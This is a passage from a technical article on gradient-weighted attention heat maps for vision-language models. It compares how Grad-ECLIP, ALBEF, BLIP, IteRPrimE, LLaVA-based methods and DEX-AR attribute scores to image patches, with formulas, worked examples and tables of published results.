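In the original layer, each head compares 64 channels of the query and key and has its own softmax, so one head can attend to the dog while another attends to the bed. The single head compares all 768 channels and applies the resulting weights to every channel of the values. Its softmax input is the sum of the 12 heads' dot products divided by $\sqrt{768}$, which is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times the average input of the original heads. Where the heads agree on a patch, the single softmax is more concentrated than theirs, which worsens the sparseness that Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

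Cui and Fan measured the effect on two pictures, each with its own text. They report similarities on CLIP's usual scale, where a cosine of 0.29 becomes 29.

| Image | Text | Original CLIP | Last image layer with one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| B | B | 35.06 | 17.50 |
| B | A | 16.26 | 22.53 |
| A | B | 14.11 | 15.71 |

After the change, a wrong pair gets the highest score. On 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-V2, the share that CLIP classified correctly fell from 55.90% to 2.22%. Changing the last eight layers of the text encoder, as Grad-ECLIP does for its word maps, lowered the share less, to 31.29%.

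Cui and Fan draw two principles from this. A map should be faithful to the original model, and it should agree with the model's performance, so a model that can no longer match texts to images should not get convincing maps. The first principle is hard to dispute, but heat maps usually don't meet the second, because rescaling them for display hides how high the score is.

The collapse of the score also harms the map less than one might expect, because it changes only $g$ in $g\cdot u_i$. The tokens entering the last block stay the same, and so do the values $u_i$ computed from them. In the linear model described above, $g$ would not depend on the attention, and the first stage would give the same map with any number of heads. In CLIP, the MLP and the normalisation make $g$ depend on $o$, so some error remains, but the text still largely determines which direction increases the score.

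Zhao and colleagues' deletion test supports this. A model that classifies about 2% of photographs correctly can't average 0.384 accuracy during insertion, so they must have tested the maps on the unaltered CLIP. The maps highlight pixels that matter to the original model, even though they contain the gradient of a different one. Grad-ECLIP is therefore a useful heuristic for CLIP, but its map is not a decomposition of CLIP's own similarity.

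There appears to be no published reply to the critique. In their earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues use pictures to justify the single head. With all 12 heads, the map for an object also highlighted some of its surroundings, while the single-head map stayed on the object. But if the original CLIP uses the surroundings, a faithful map should show them. The paper gives no deletion or insertion figures for the 12-head version, so it is unclear which version is more faithful.

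The change isn't necessary for the first stage in any case. In the unaltered model, the gradients of a patch's 12 attention weights add up to

$$\sum_h\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i^h} = \sum_h g^h\cdot u_i^h = g\cdot u_i$$

with the correct $g$. A program can compute this from an ordinary run of CLIP. To include the attention that CLIP actually used, it can multiply each term by $a_i^h$ before adding.

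### The loosened weight

The remaining objection is that $\lambda_i$ only loosely corrects for how much attention a patch received. A patch with a large $g\cdot u_i$ would raise the score if the [CLS] token attended to it more, but the token may have attended to it very little. Cui and Fan describe a map that highlights such patches as showing where the model ideally should attend. The softmax weight $a_i$ corrects for this, but a patch with almost no attention can still have a $\lambda_i$ of 0.5.

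To show the difference, Cui and Fan made the attention map the only adjustable part of the single-head model and changed it step by step to raise the similarity. As the similarity rose, the product of attention and gradient gave better maps. The loosened weights stayed the same because they depend only on the queries and keys.

The loosened weights can even reverse the order of two patches. In Cui and Fan's example, the query is $(1, 0)$ and the keys are $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the softmax gives the second patch more attention, about 61% with the usual scaling. The algorithm that Cui and Fan attribute to Grad-ECLIP first scales the query and keys to length one. This removes the second key's advantage from having length 2, and the cosines are 0.80 and 0.71. The algorithm then rescales the smaller cosine to 0 and the larger to 1, so the first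 patch gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Cui and Fan print 8.60 for the first patch, which must be an error because these weights cannot exceed 1, but correcting it does not change the order.

However, it depends on scaling the keys. Zhao and colleagues' printed formula rescales the dot products instead, which would give 0 and 1 and preserve the order. Implementing Grad-ECLIP from the formula therefore produces different weights from following the algorithm in the critique.

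Two papers report opposite results on whether the loosened weight helps in deletion and insertion tests. Zhao and colleagues found that it improved both scores slightly. Cui and Fan ran a similar test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that maps without the weight did better at all ten steps of both deletion and insertion. At the fifth step, accuracy under deletion, where lower is better, was 0.183 without the weight and 0.216 with it. Under insertion, where higher is better, it was 0.457 without the weight and 0.397 with it. Cui and Fan give the step as 10% of the pixels, but some accuracy remained after the tenth deletion, so the real steps were probably smaller. The two tests also used different numbers of photographs, and neither paper explains the disagreement. The weight's clearest benefit is in localisation, where it raised the share of heat on the object from 0.441 to 0.600.

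## Reading the map from cross-attention between text and image

In CLIP, a caption affects the heat map only through the gradient. In the cross-attention layers of a fusion encoder such as ALBEF or BLIP, the attention weights also change with the caption. Each text token has its own row of weights, so we can draw separate heat maps for "dog" and "bed". Producing a single map requires combining many heads and words, and the order in which they are combined can change which patch is brightest.

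### One layer, step by step

Suppose the photograph of the dog is paired with the caption "a dog on a white bed". The caption has eight text tokens, including a [CLS] token at the front and a separator at the end. After fine-tuning, ALBEF takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, which it splits into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The image encoder adds its own [CLS] token, so there are 577 image tokens.

Each block of the multimodal encoder has three steps. The text tokens first exchange information through self-attention. They then draw on the image through cross-attention, and finally each text token passes separately through an MLP. With $Y$ for the text tokens and $X$ for the image tokens, one head of the cross-attention step computes

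$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{(YW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big), \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\,u_i$$

The entry $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight from text token $j$ to image token $i$, and $u_i$ is the value vector of image token $i$, a row of $XW_V$. The output $o_j$ belongs to text token $j$. The sizes below are for a base-size model with 12 heads.

| Tensor | Size | Place for each patch? |
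|---|---|---|
| Text tokens entering the layer | 8 × 768 | No |
| Image tokens entering the layer | 577 × 768 | Yes, in the rows |
| Keys and values of one head | 577 × 64 | Yes, in the rows |
| Cross-attention map of one head | 8 × 577 | Yes, in the columns |
| Output of one head | 8 × 64 | No |
| Output of the MLP | 8 × 768 | No |

Wall and colleagues name the normalised image-side input and the attention map as two tensors in a cross-attention layer that keep the layout of the image. The keys and values keep it too, because they are linear projections of that input. The weighted sum then combines the patches, so everything after it has one row per text token. The output for "dog" may contain a lot of visual information, but reshaping these rows into a grid would not recover the image layout.

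Unlike CLIP's score, ALBEF's matching score has a gradient at the image encoder's final patch tokens, because the multimodal encoder computes a key and a value from each one.

The values and the attention map are closely related. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to $o_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}} = g_j\cdot u_i, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j A_{ji}\,g_j$$

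and multiplying the second gradient by the value gives

$$u_i\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j A_{ji}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ji}}$$

Applying entrywise weighting to the values and summing over channels gives the same map as applying it to the attention map and summing over the text tokens, as long as the program sets nothing to zero before the sum. The attention map has the advantage of splitting the total by word.

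### A heat map for each word

With pooled weighting, each head gets one weight per word. For $N$ patches and $H$ heads, Wall and colleagues write the map for text token $j$ as

$$\alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}, \qquad L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{h,j}\,A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

The column for the image's own [CLS] token drops out, as before.

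Entrywise weighting keeps a separate gradient for every patch:

$$L_{ji} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\Big)A^h_{ji}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so setting negative gradients to zero has the same effect as setting negative products to zero. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula and adds up the maps of all the words. Averaging them instead gives the same picture, because rescaling for display removes the constant factor.

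The softmax makes each row of $A$ add up to one, whatever the word. The token "teapot" still distributes all its attention over the image tokens when the photograph contains no teapot, and so do tokens like "a" and "on". A row of raw attention therefore always has a brightest patch. Weighting the attention by its gradient can remove that patch if more attention there would lower the score.

### The order of clamping and averaging

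Many descriptions say only that the map is the gradient times the attention, averaged over heads. That leaves open when the program averages and when it clamps, which means setting negative values to zero. Suppose an image has two patches and a layer has two heads, with these values in the row for "dog":

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, head 1 | 1 | 0 |
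| Attention, head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, head 2 | −2 | 0.5 |

Four reasonable procedures give four different maps.

| Procedure | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, clamp each entry, average the heads | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Multiply, average the heads, clamp | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average attention and gradient over the heads, multiply, clamp | 0 | 0.125 |
| Pool each head's gradients into a weight, sum the heads, clamp | 0.25 | 0 |

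Patch 1 is brighter in the first map, the patches are equally bright in the second, only patch 2 is bright in the third, and only patch 1 is bright in the fourth.

The procedures disagree because attention to patch 1 lowers the score in the second head. The first procedure clamps each entry, which removes this negative contribution, so its map shows only the support a patch receives. The second procedure lets positive and negative contributions from different heads cancel. Its values are proportional to a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if "dog" stopped attending to the patch in both heads, which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for patch 1 and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 for patch 2. The third procedure multiplies the average attention by the average gradient, so it pairs one head's attention with the other's gradient. Most of the attention to patch 1 comes from the first head, where it raises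 the score, but the second head makes the average gradient negative, at −0.5. The fourth procedure pools the gradients, replacing both in the second head with their mean of −0.75, so patch 2's positive contribution becomes negative.

The second procedure is the easiest to interpret, though its estimate still ignores the attention that the softmax would move to other patches. The third is hard to justify, but published descriptions can be read that way. In *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) use BLIP to link the words of a caption to regions of an image. In the main text, they say they aggregate the 12 attention matrices of a layer. In the appendix, they describe multiplying attention and gradient for each head and then averaging the products, and they don't mention clamping. In the example, these two readings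 give (0, 0.125) and (0.20, 0.20).

The order of clamping and summing also matters when combining the maps for several words. If a patch has a positive value in the map for "white" and a negative value in the map for "dog", clamping each map before the sum keeps only the positive value.

### Words that lose their gradient

The matching classifier uses only the text [CLS] token at the end of the multimodal encoder. In the last block, the text tokens exchange no more information after they draw on the image, so whatever "dog" takes from the image there can't reach [CLS]. With $j = 0$ for [CLS],

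$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}} = 0 \quad\text{for every } j \neq 0 \text{ in the last block}$$

The last-block map for "dog" is therefore blank for every image and caption. One block earlier, "dog" can affect the score only through the last self-attention step, so its gradient is small if the attention weight from [CLS] to "dog" is small there. In earlier blocks, information from "dog" has more routes to the score.

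Wall and colleagues describe a variant for this case. It takes the head weights from the [CLS] row and applies them to the attention of the chosen word:

$$\hat\alpha_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{0i}}, \qquad \hat L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat\alpha_h\,A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Suppose "dog" has the same attention as in the two-head example, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), but all its gradients are zero because this is the last block. If the [CLS] row gives the heads weights of 0.5 and −0.1, patch 1 gets 0.38 and patch 2 gets 0.02. The map is no longer blank and can be mistaken for a map of the evidence for "dog", even though changing where "dog" attends in this block would not change the score. It shows where the word attended in heads that were useful to [CLS]. This gives some information about the word, since all rows of a head share the same projections,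 but it doesn't show that the word's attention contributed to the match.

A user can explain the score at the last block by drawing the [CLS] row, which does affect the score. This gives one map for the whole caption. An earlier block is better for mapping a single word's contribution.

Wall and colleagues show the effect on one picture, using a base-size BLIP fine-tuned for image-text matching on COCO. They differentiated the match logit and drew a pooled map for every text token at every cross-attention layer. The highlighted regions varied between words and, for the same word, between layers. Maps from the middle layers tended to be more concentrated, while some late maps for tokens other than [CLS] were diffuse or empty. Even with one weighting method, an eight-token caption and 12 layers would give 96 maps of the same matching score.

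### ALBEF's two variants

Li and colleagues, who developed ALBEF, fine-tuned the model on RefCOCO+ photographs and phrases for five epochs, without bounding boxes, before comparing its two kinds of heat map on that dataset. The two kinds of map differed in more than the target score and the attribution tensor.

| | Similarity variant | Matching variant |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | Image-text similarity | Matching score |
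| Attribution tensor | Self-attention, last layer of the image encoder | Cross-attention, third layer of the multimodal encoder |
| Attention changes with the phrase | No | Yes |
| Rows in the map | The image's [CLS] token | All text tokens, averaged |

Both variants, with accuracies between 40% and 66%, are far ahead of the two earlier methods in the comparison, which never exceeded 37% on any part of the data. The variants differ from each other in many ways, so the gap between them can't be credited to cross-attention alone.

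The two variants also differ in the choice of layer. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of each cross-attention layer on the validation set and found the third most accurate. For the similarity variant, they report only the last layer. Some of the 6.9-point lead on the validation set may therefore come from selecting the best cross-attention layer. That selection is less likely to explain the leads of 5.8 and 6.1 points on the two test sets, but it still used annotated boxes in a task that is meant to do without them.

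ALBEF's original training data also included the validation and test photographs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They expect little effect, because these photographs are a very small part of the 14 million training images. The overlap applies to both variants, so it is a bigger concern when comparing ALBEF with earlier methods than when comparing the two maps.

As evidence that cross-attention maps capture finer details, Li and colleagues show pictures in which the map responds to words such as "larger" and "curled". They also repeated the comparison with human attention from the original Grad-CAM work, using a version of ALBEF with an added decoder that writes answers. They computed maps at the third cross-attention layer for the correct answer. The rank correlation with the places where people looked was 0.205, which is weak but above the 0.136 that Selvaraju and colleagues found for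 an older model. Li and colleagues call it high. In this version of ALBEF, the words of the question keep their gradient in the last block because the decoder uses all the text tokens, not only [CLS].

### The choice of layer

BLIP has 12 cross-attention layers, twice as many as ALBEF. In *Visual Analytics*, Li and colleagues tested all 12 on RefCOCO+ in four ways, using either BLIP's matching branch or its captioning branch, and either the raw cross-attention or its product with the gradient. The gradient-weighted map from layer 7 of the matching branch was clearly the most accurate. They attribute its advantage over raw attention to cases where a word attends strongly to a patch but the gradient is close to zero, so the attention hardly affects the score.

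They then tested the 12 heads of layer 7 separately. Three were much more accurate than the others, but averaging all 12 worked about as well as using the best single head. Averaging is therefore a sensible default in this layer, since it requires no search for good heads. The result also suggests that the gradient weighting suppresses much of what the weaker heads would otherwise add, but confirming this would require comparing averaged raw attention with raw attention from single heads.

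The best layer was in the middle of the stack in both ALBEF and BLIP. One possible explanation is the loss of gradient. Towards the end of the encoder, most words have little or no influence on the matching score, so averaging over the words increasingly gives a map for [CLS] alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because raw attention maps from the late layers, which use no gradient, also scored well below the best map. Attention in those layers may be less tied to the objects that the words name.

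Layer numbers are easy to misread across papers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025) say in *IteRPrimE* that they read ALBEF's "8th cross-attention layer", but ALBEF has only six. Its text encoder comes from the first six layers of a 12-layer language model, and its multimodal encoder, which has the cross-attention, comes from the last six. If Wang and colleagues number all 12 from zero, layer 8 is the third with cross-attention, which performed best for ALBEF's developers. If they number from one, it is the second. In the BLIP comparison, "layer 7" is the eighth layer if the count starts at zero, as the count of heads does in that appendix. Tiong and colleagues also chose BLIP's eighth cross-attention layer.

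### Choosing patches to answer a question

Tiong and colleagues use the map as a working part of a system. Plug-and-Play VQA answers questions about images with a language model that has only ever been trained on text. The language model can't process the image, so BLIP has to describe it in words, and a generic description often leaves out what the question is about. The system works as follows:

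1. BLIP's matching branch receives the image and the question. A backward pass gives the gradient of its score at the eighth cross-attention layer.
2. The entrywise formula, averaged over heads and summed over the words of the question, gives each patch a relevance value.
3. The program draws 20 patches at random, with probabilities proportional to their relevance.
4. BLIP's captioning branch writes a caption from those patches alone.
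5. After 100 captions, each from a new draw, the language model reads the captions and the question and writes an answer.

In one example, the question asks for the colour of a bird's eyes. Captions of the whole picture mention a bird perched on a tree, and the language model answers "green". The captions from the selected patches include "yellow eye", and it answers correctly.

The target score here measures how well the image matches a question, although BLIP was trained to match images with captions. The map can show which patches fit "bird" and "eyes", but it can't show why the system answered "yellow", because the question doesn't contain that word and a different model produces the answer later.

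Tiong and colleagues compared the selection with using all the patches and with drawing patches uniformly at random. The figures are percentage accuracies on three sets of questions, with a three-billion-parameter language model.

| Patches used for the captions | Captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.4 | 10.3 | 25.9 |
| All | 5 | 53.5 | 26.6 | 36.5 |
| Uniform random draw | 5 | 52.0 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
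| Draw weighted by the map | 5 | 56.3 | 27.0 | 37.9 |
| All | 100 | 58.6 | 31.9 | 39.8 |
| Uniform random draw | 100 | 58.4 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| Draw weighted by the map | 100 | 62.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |

The uniform draw controls for variety, since captions of random patches are more varied and that alone might help. With 100 captions, weighting the draw by the map adds 3.7 points on VQAv2, 1.7 on OK-VQA and 1.9 on GQA over the uniform draw. The patches the map favours are therefore more useful for answering the question than patches in general. Tiong and colleagues also counted how often at least one caption contained the correct answer word for word, leaving out yes-or-no questions. Draws weighted by the map did best on this measure too, reaching 84.0% with 100 captions.

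These results don't show how much the gradient contributes, because the table has no row for patches sampled in proportion to raw cross-attention, which might have done nearly as well. Tiong and colleagues justify using the gradient by pointing out that many attention heads are redundant and that the gradient can filter out uninformative weights.

The choice of layer also seems to matter less in this system than in the tests on RefCOCO+. Tiong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the layer and accuracy on VQAv2. The best and worst layers differed by at most 3%, though that is nearly as large as the whole gain over the uniform draw. They ran this test with 50 patches per caption instead of 20. More patches bring the selection closer to the whole image, so the test probably understates how much the layer matters in the final system.

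### Giving some words more weight

Adding up the maps of all the words works for a short phrase such as "green shirt", where both words refer to the same place. Longer phrases often name several things. In "a man standing next to a young girl on a grassy hillside", the man is the target, but the sum also includes the maps for "girl" and "hillside". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Referring Image Segmentation with Intra Chunk and Inter Chunk Consistency*, had already found that word-by-word Grad-CAM from a matching model misses important relationships in meaning. Wang and colleagues object more specifically that a plain average treats every word equally.

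IteRPrimE outlines the object that a phrase describes, without training for the task. It computes entrywise maps from ALBEF with the matching score as the target, then changes how the words are combined. A language parser first discards words such as "a" and "on", keeping [CLS], nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals. An algorithm then selects the rightmost noun in the leftmost noun phrase as the primary word, which gives "car" for "partially damaged car".

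IteRPrimE emphasises the primary word in two ways. The first adds an extra copy of the primary word's map for each other word the parser keeps, then averages the maps. If the parser keeps seven tokens, the primary word's share of the average rises from 1/7 (14%) to 7/13 (54%). The second gives more weight to patches where the primary word attends more than the rest of the phrase. It subtracts each context word's attention from the primary word's, scales the difference, and multiplies it by the primary word's gradient and map. Because that map already contains the gradient, the gradient is multiplied in twice, which favours the few patches where it is largest.

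To turn the map into an outline, a separate segmentation model proposes 200 regions. The program keeps those that contain the map's brightest point and are not too fragmented, then picks the one with the highest average heat. Wang and colleagues report the mean overlap with the correct outline on RefCOCO, whose phrases average 3.6 words, and on RefCOCOg, whose phrases average 8.4.

| How the word maps combine | RefCOCO, test A | RefCOCOg, test |
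|---|---|---|
| Average over all words | 43.4 | 41.3 |
| Average over content words | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Content words, with attention differences | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Content words, with the primary word repeated | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Both changes | 46.5 | 45.8 |

Repeating the primary word accounts for almost the entire gain over the content-word average, and the attention differences add at most 0.1 points. The gain is also larger for longer phrases, at 3.8 points compared with 1.5 for shorter ones. This supports the objection, because longer phrases contain more nouns that can pull the average away from the target.

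The emphasis relies on the first noun phrase to identify the target, so it helps less when another word makes the distinction. In "guy on right", the noun fits every man in the picture. Self-attention in the text encoder may add some information about "right" to the token "guy", but apparently not enough. On RefCOCO's test A, the full system reached an overlap of only 36.5 on phrases with a position word, compared with 55.0 on the others.

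IteRPrimE also computes the map up to three times. After each round it blocks cross-attention to the brightest patches, runs ALBEF again, and blends the new map with the old one. Wang and colleagues intend this to widen maps that cover only part of an object and to let the model correct a wrong first choice. The gain was small, from 46.1 to 46.5 on RefCOCO's test A and from 45.1 to 45.8 on RefCOCOg. The printed blocking rule seems incomplete. It blocks every patch whose value is at least 0.5 after a sigmoid, which includes every patch with a non-negative value. The rule would therefore block nearly the whole image unless the program rescales the map first.

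Blocking also changes what the heat map explains. From the second round on, the gradient is that of a matching score computed with the brightest patches blocked. A patch that lights up then may be one that ALBEF would use only if better evidence were missing. This can help complete an outline of the man on the hillside, but the blended map no longer explains the matching score ALBEF gives the original image and phrase.

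## Generative models: explaining a word, an answer or a whole response

In LLaVA and many other generative models, words and image tokens share one sequence, so a word's attention weights on the image tokens are part of an ordinary self-attention map rather than a separate cross-attention map, as in ALBEF and BLIP. Each generated token has its own logit, so a user also has to decide how much of the output to explain.

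### Image and words in one sequence

LLaVA-1.5 resizes each image to 336 × 336 pixels, and its image encoder, a CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. An adapter converts each patch token into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The question follows these 576 vectors in the sequence, and the model adds each word of its answer to the end as it generates the answer.

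Attention in the language model is causal, which means that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The self-attention map therefore falls into blocks:

| Token that receives | From image tokens | From the question | From the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token | Earlier ones | Nothing | Nothing |
| Question word | All | Earlier words | Nothing |
| Answer word | All | All | Earlier words |

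The two lower blocks in the first column perform the function of cross-attention. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) calls this design "early fusion" and uses "deep fusion" for models with separate cross-attention layers.

In BLIP's cross-attention map, a word's weights over the image tokens add up to one. In LLaVA's text-to-image block, they add up to less than one because the softmax covers the whole row, including the text. A word may have 4% of its attention weight on the image and 96% on other words, but rescaling for display makes its map look as bright as one from BLIP.

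The image tokens also come before the question, so their hidden states (their vectors inside the language model) are the same whatever the user asks. As in CLIP, the words affect a map built on these states only through the gradient. PaliGemma is an exception because its image tokens and prompt words attend to each other.

Florence-2 does have cross-attention, but the columns of its cross-attention map include prompt words as well as image tokens. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encoder processes the image and the prompt together, and the decoder, which writes the answer, attends to the combined output. A program therefore has to select the image columns here too.

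### Octo and the word "cross-attention"

Some papers use the term "cross-attention" for the text-image block of a self-attention map. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) studies Octo, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The paper uses Grad-CAM as a baseline for finding the objects that influence the robot, and describes Grad-CAM's attribution tensor as the cross-attention between image and task tokens at layer 6 of 12, averaged over heads and task tokens.

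*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot model that turns an instruction into 16 tokens and a picture from the main camera into 256. Both enter one sequence with self-attention, and the paper describes no cross-attention module. The sequence also contains readout tokens, from which a small separate network computes the robot's movements.

The label doesn't specify which tokens form the rows. Ghosh and colleagues write that image tokens can attend to the instruction, but they don't mention the instruction attending to image tokens. If the model doesn't allow that, the block has image tokens in its rows and words in its columns, the reverse of BLIP. A bright patch is then one whose token attended to the instruction.

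In either direction, the block leaves out the most direct route from the image to the movement, the attention of the readout tokens to the image tokens. A patch could influence the arm's movement through this attention and still be dark on the heat map. That may be one reason why the Grad-CAM map missed most of the distracting objects to which the robot was sensitive in an example from Hancock and colleagues. They also don't name a target score in their description of the baseline, and Octo has no word logit to default to because it outputs movements.

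### How much of the output to explain

Suppose LLaVA answers a question about the photograph with "A dog is lying on the bed". In the table, $z_t$ is the logit of the word the model generated at step $t$, and $p_t$ is that word's probability given the image, the question and all earlier words.

| Target score | Formula | What a bright patch means |
|---|---|---|
| One word's logit | $z_t$ | It raised this word's score, given the words before it |
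| Sum of logits | $\sum_t z_t$ | It raised the scores of the chosen words in total |
| Log-probability of the response | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | It made this wording more likely than others |

The last target is the logarithm of the full response's probability, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, write as the product of all the $p_t$. Like the softmax over prompts in CLIP, it brings in a comparison with rivals, which here are all the other words in the vocabulary. For an activation $A$,

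$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial A} = (1-p_t)\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A} - \text{average gradient of the rival logits}\Big)$$

where the average weights each rival by its probability. For a single word, the factor $1-p_t$ only scales the map. In a sum over words it changes the pattern, because words of which the model is almost certain nearly drop out. If "dog" has a probability of 0.99 and "lying" has 0.5, because "sitting" was also plausible, "lying" gets 50 times the weight. The map may then show the dog's posture more than the dog. A user who wants to know where the model found the dog should differentiate the score of that word alone.

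Dong and Crisan sum the highest logit at each position of the sequence:

$$y = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_v z_{s,v}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Their text presents this as a way to cover a response word by word, but they define the sequence as the image tokens and the question. In a causal model, the logits at each position predict the next token, so only the last position of the input concerns the answer, and only its first word. For LLaVA-1.5 and a short question, that is one term out of nearly 600. The other terms are predictions of what follows each patch or question word. To cover the answer, a program has to run the model on the image, question and finished answer, and add up only the positions that predict answer words.

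### When earlier words supply a later one

All these targets hold the earlier words fixed. If a model has written "the Eiffel", it can predict "Tower" almost without the image. The gradient of the "Tower" logit at the image tokens is probably small, but rescaling still turns it into a full-strength heat map. The model used the visual evidence for the tower when it chose "Eiffel", and no gradient passes through that choice because the chosen word is then treated as input.

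Image information can also reach a later word through the hidden states of earlier words. Whether the heat map includes this route depends on the tensor used for attribution. A gradient at the image tokens of a middle layer includes the route to the extent that later layers use it. The latest token's attention row in one layer shows only the direct contribution of the image tokens to that token.

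Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the indirect route matters. A model describes a picture of an officer, and the evidence from the officer's cap reaches the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only direct contributions, the cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches. Following the strongest path moves it to 51st, and counting all paths moves it to 2nd. Their method, VTRACE, uses no gradients. It estimates a table $W$ of direct contributions between tokens from the attention weights and values, then adds up paths of every length:

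$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2W^2 + \gamma^3W^3 + \dots = (I-\gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. This is one picture chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the direct map goes so wrong.

VTRACE also estimates how much a response depends on the image at all, which a rescaled heat map cannot show. It masks the image tokens, the text tokens and then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. With $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ for the three drops, the image's contribution is

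$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

If the drops are 4, 10 and 12, the image contributes 3 of the 12, or a quarter.

### Grad-CAM on image tokens, and DEX-AR

As a baseline for their own method, Bousselham and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the hidden states of the image tokens. With $Z_{im}$ for entry $m$ of image token $i$ at some layer, the map for word $t$ is

$$E_i^t = \sum_m \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(Z_{im}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial Z_{im}}\Big)$$

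The program adds up these maps over the generated words. Each map uses entrywise weighting and applies the ReLU before summing over entries. A patch whose entries contribute 3 and −3 therefore gets 3, even though the contributions cancel, while a patch with 1 and 0.5 gets 1.5. The formula doesn't specify a layer, but the last layer's output cannot be used, because image tokens have no gradient there, for the same reason as CLIP's final patch tokens.

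DEX-AR itself reads attention maps and uses a different target score in each layer. A language model normally converts hidden states into logits only after the last layer. DEX-AR applies the same conversion to the latest token after every layer $l$, which gives an intermediate logit $z^{(l)}$ for the chosen word. It differentiates this logit with respect to the attention weights $a_i^{l,h}$ from the latest token to each other token, in head $h$ of the same layer. Each head gets a weight

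$$w^{l,h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}\frac{\partial z^{(l)}}{\partial a_i^{l,h}} - \max_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}\frac{\partial z^{(l)}}{\partial a_j^{l,h}}\Big)$$

and the map for the word is

$$E_i = \sum_l\sum_h w^{l,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z^{(l)}}{\partial a_i^{l,h}}\Big)$$

The paper's main formula omits the inner ReLU, but the full version in its ablation tests (which switch off parts of a method one at a time) includes it. A head whose largest gradient is 0.6 on the image and 0.2 on the text gets a weight of 0.4, while a head with 0.5 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0. Bousselham and colleagues use the maximum gradient so that the head weights don't favour large things such as the sky over small ones such as a tennis ball.

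Because the map never multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, a patch can be bright even if the word's attention weight on it is small, as in Grad-ECLIP without its loosened weight.

Using intermediate logits also changes what the map means. The map reflects how much a head moves the latest token towards the word within its own layer, but not information from the head that a later layer turns into the word. The final logit would include both, but maps from intermediate logits fit objects better. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the overlap with the objects was 36.3 for LLaVA-1.5 with intermediate logits and 33.1 with the final logit. For Florence-2, the overlap was 32.5 with intermediate logits and 26.9 with the final logit.

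DEX-AR covers a whole response by weighting each word by a similar difference, using the largest gradients over all heads and layers. Words that depend mainly on the text, such as "is", then contribute little. Bousselham and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with prepared sentences in which filler phrases like "I see" and "as well as" connected the names of objects. Their signal-to-noise score, which compares the heat from the object names with the heat from the filler, was 9.2 without either set of weights, 16.8 with the head weights alone, 89.3 with the word weights alone and 96.1 with both.

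The DEX-AR paper tested its method on LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, PaliGemma and Florence-2. For LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR's overlap with objects was well above that of the paper's version of Grad-CAM (36.3 against 28.9). For PaliGemma, it was only slightly higher (23.6 against 22.6), and Grad-CAM placed more of its heat on the objects.

### A map for each word of a question

Dong and Crisan draw maps for the words of the question instead of the answer. For question word $q$ and patch $i$, with $A$ for the attention maps and $y$ for the summed logits, they compute

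$$L_{qi} = \sum_l\sum_h A^{l,h}_{qi}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{l,h}_{qi}}\Big)$$

over one layer or a range of layers. This is the entrywise formula used with BLIP, applied to rows of a self-attention map.

The summed target affects how to read these maps. For Dong and Crisan's question "What is the average internet speed in Japan?", the sum in a causal model includes the prediction made at the word "internet". The map for that word therefore partly explains the model's prediction of the next word, such as "speed". The token just before the answer is most closely linked to the answer, and Dong and Crisan observe that its map often shows the answer's location.

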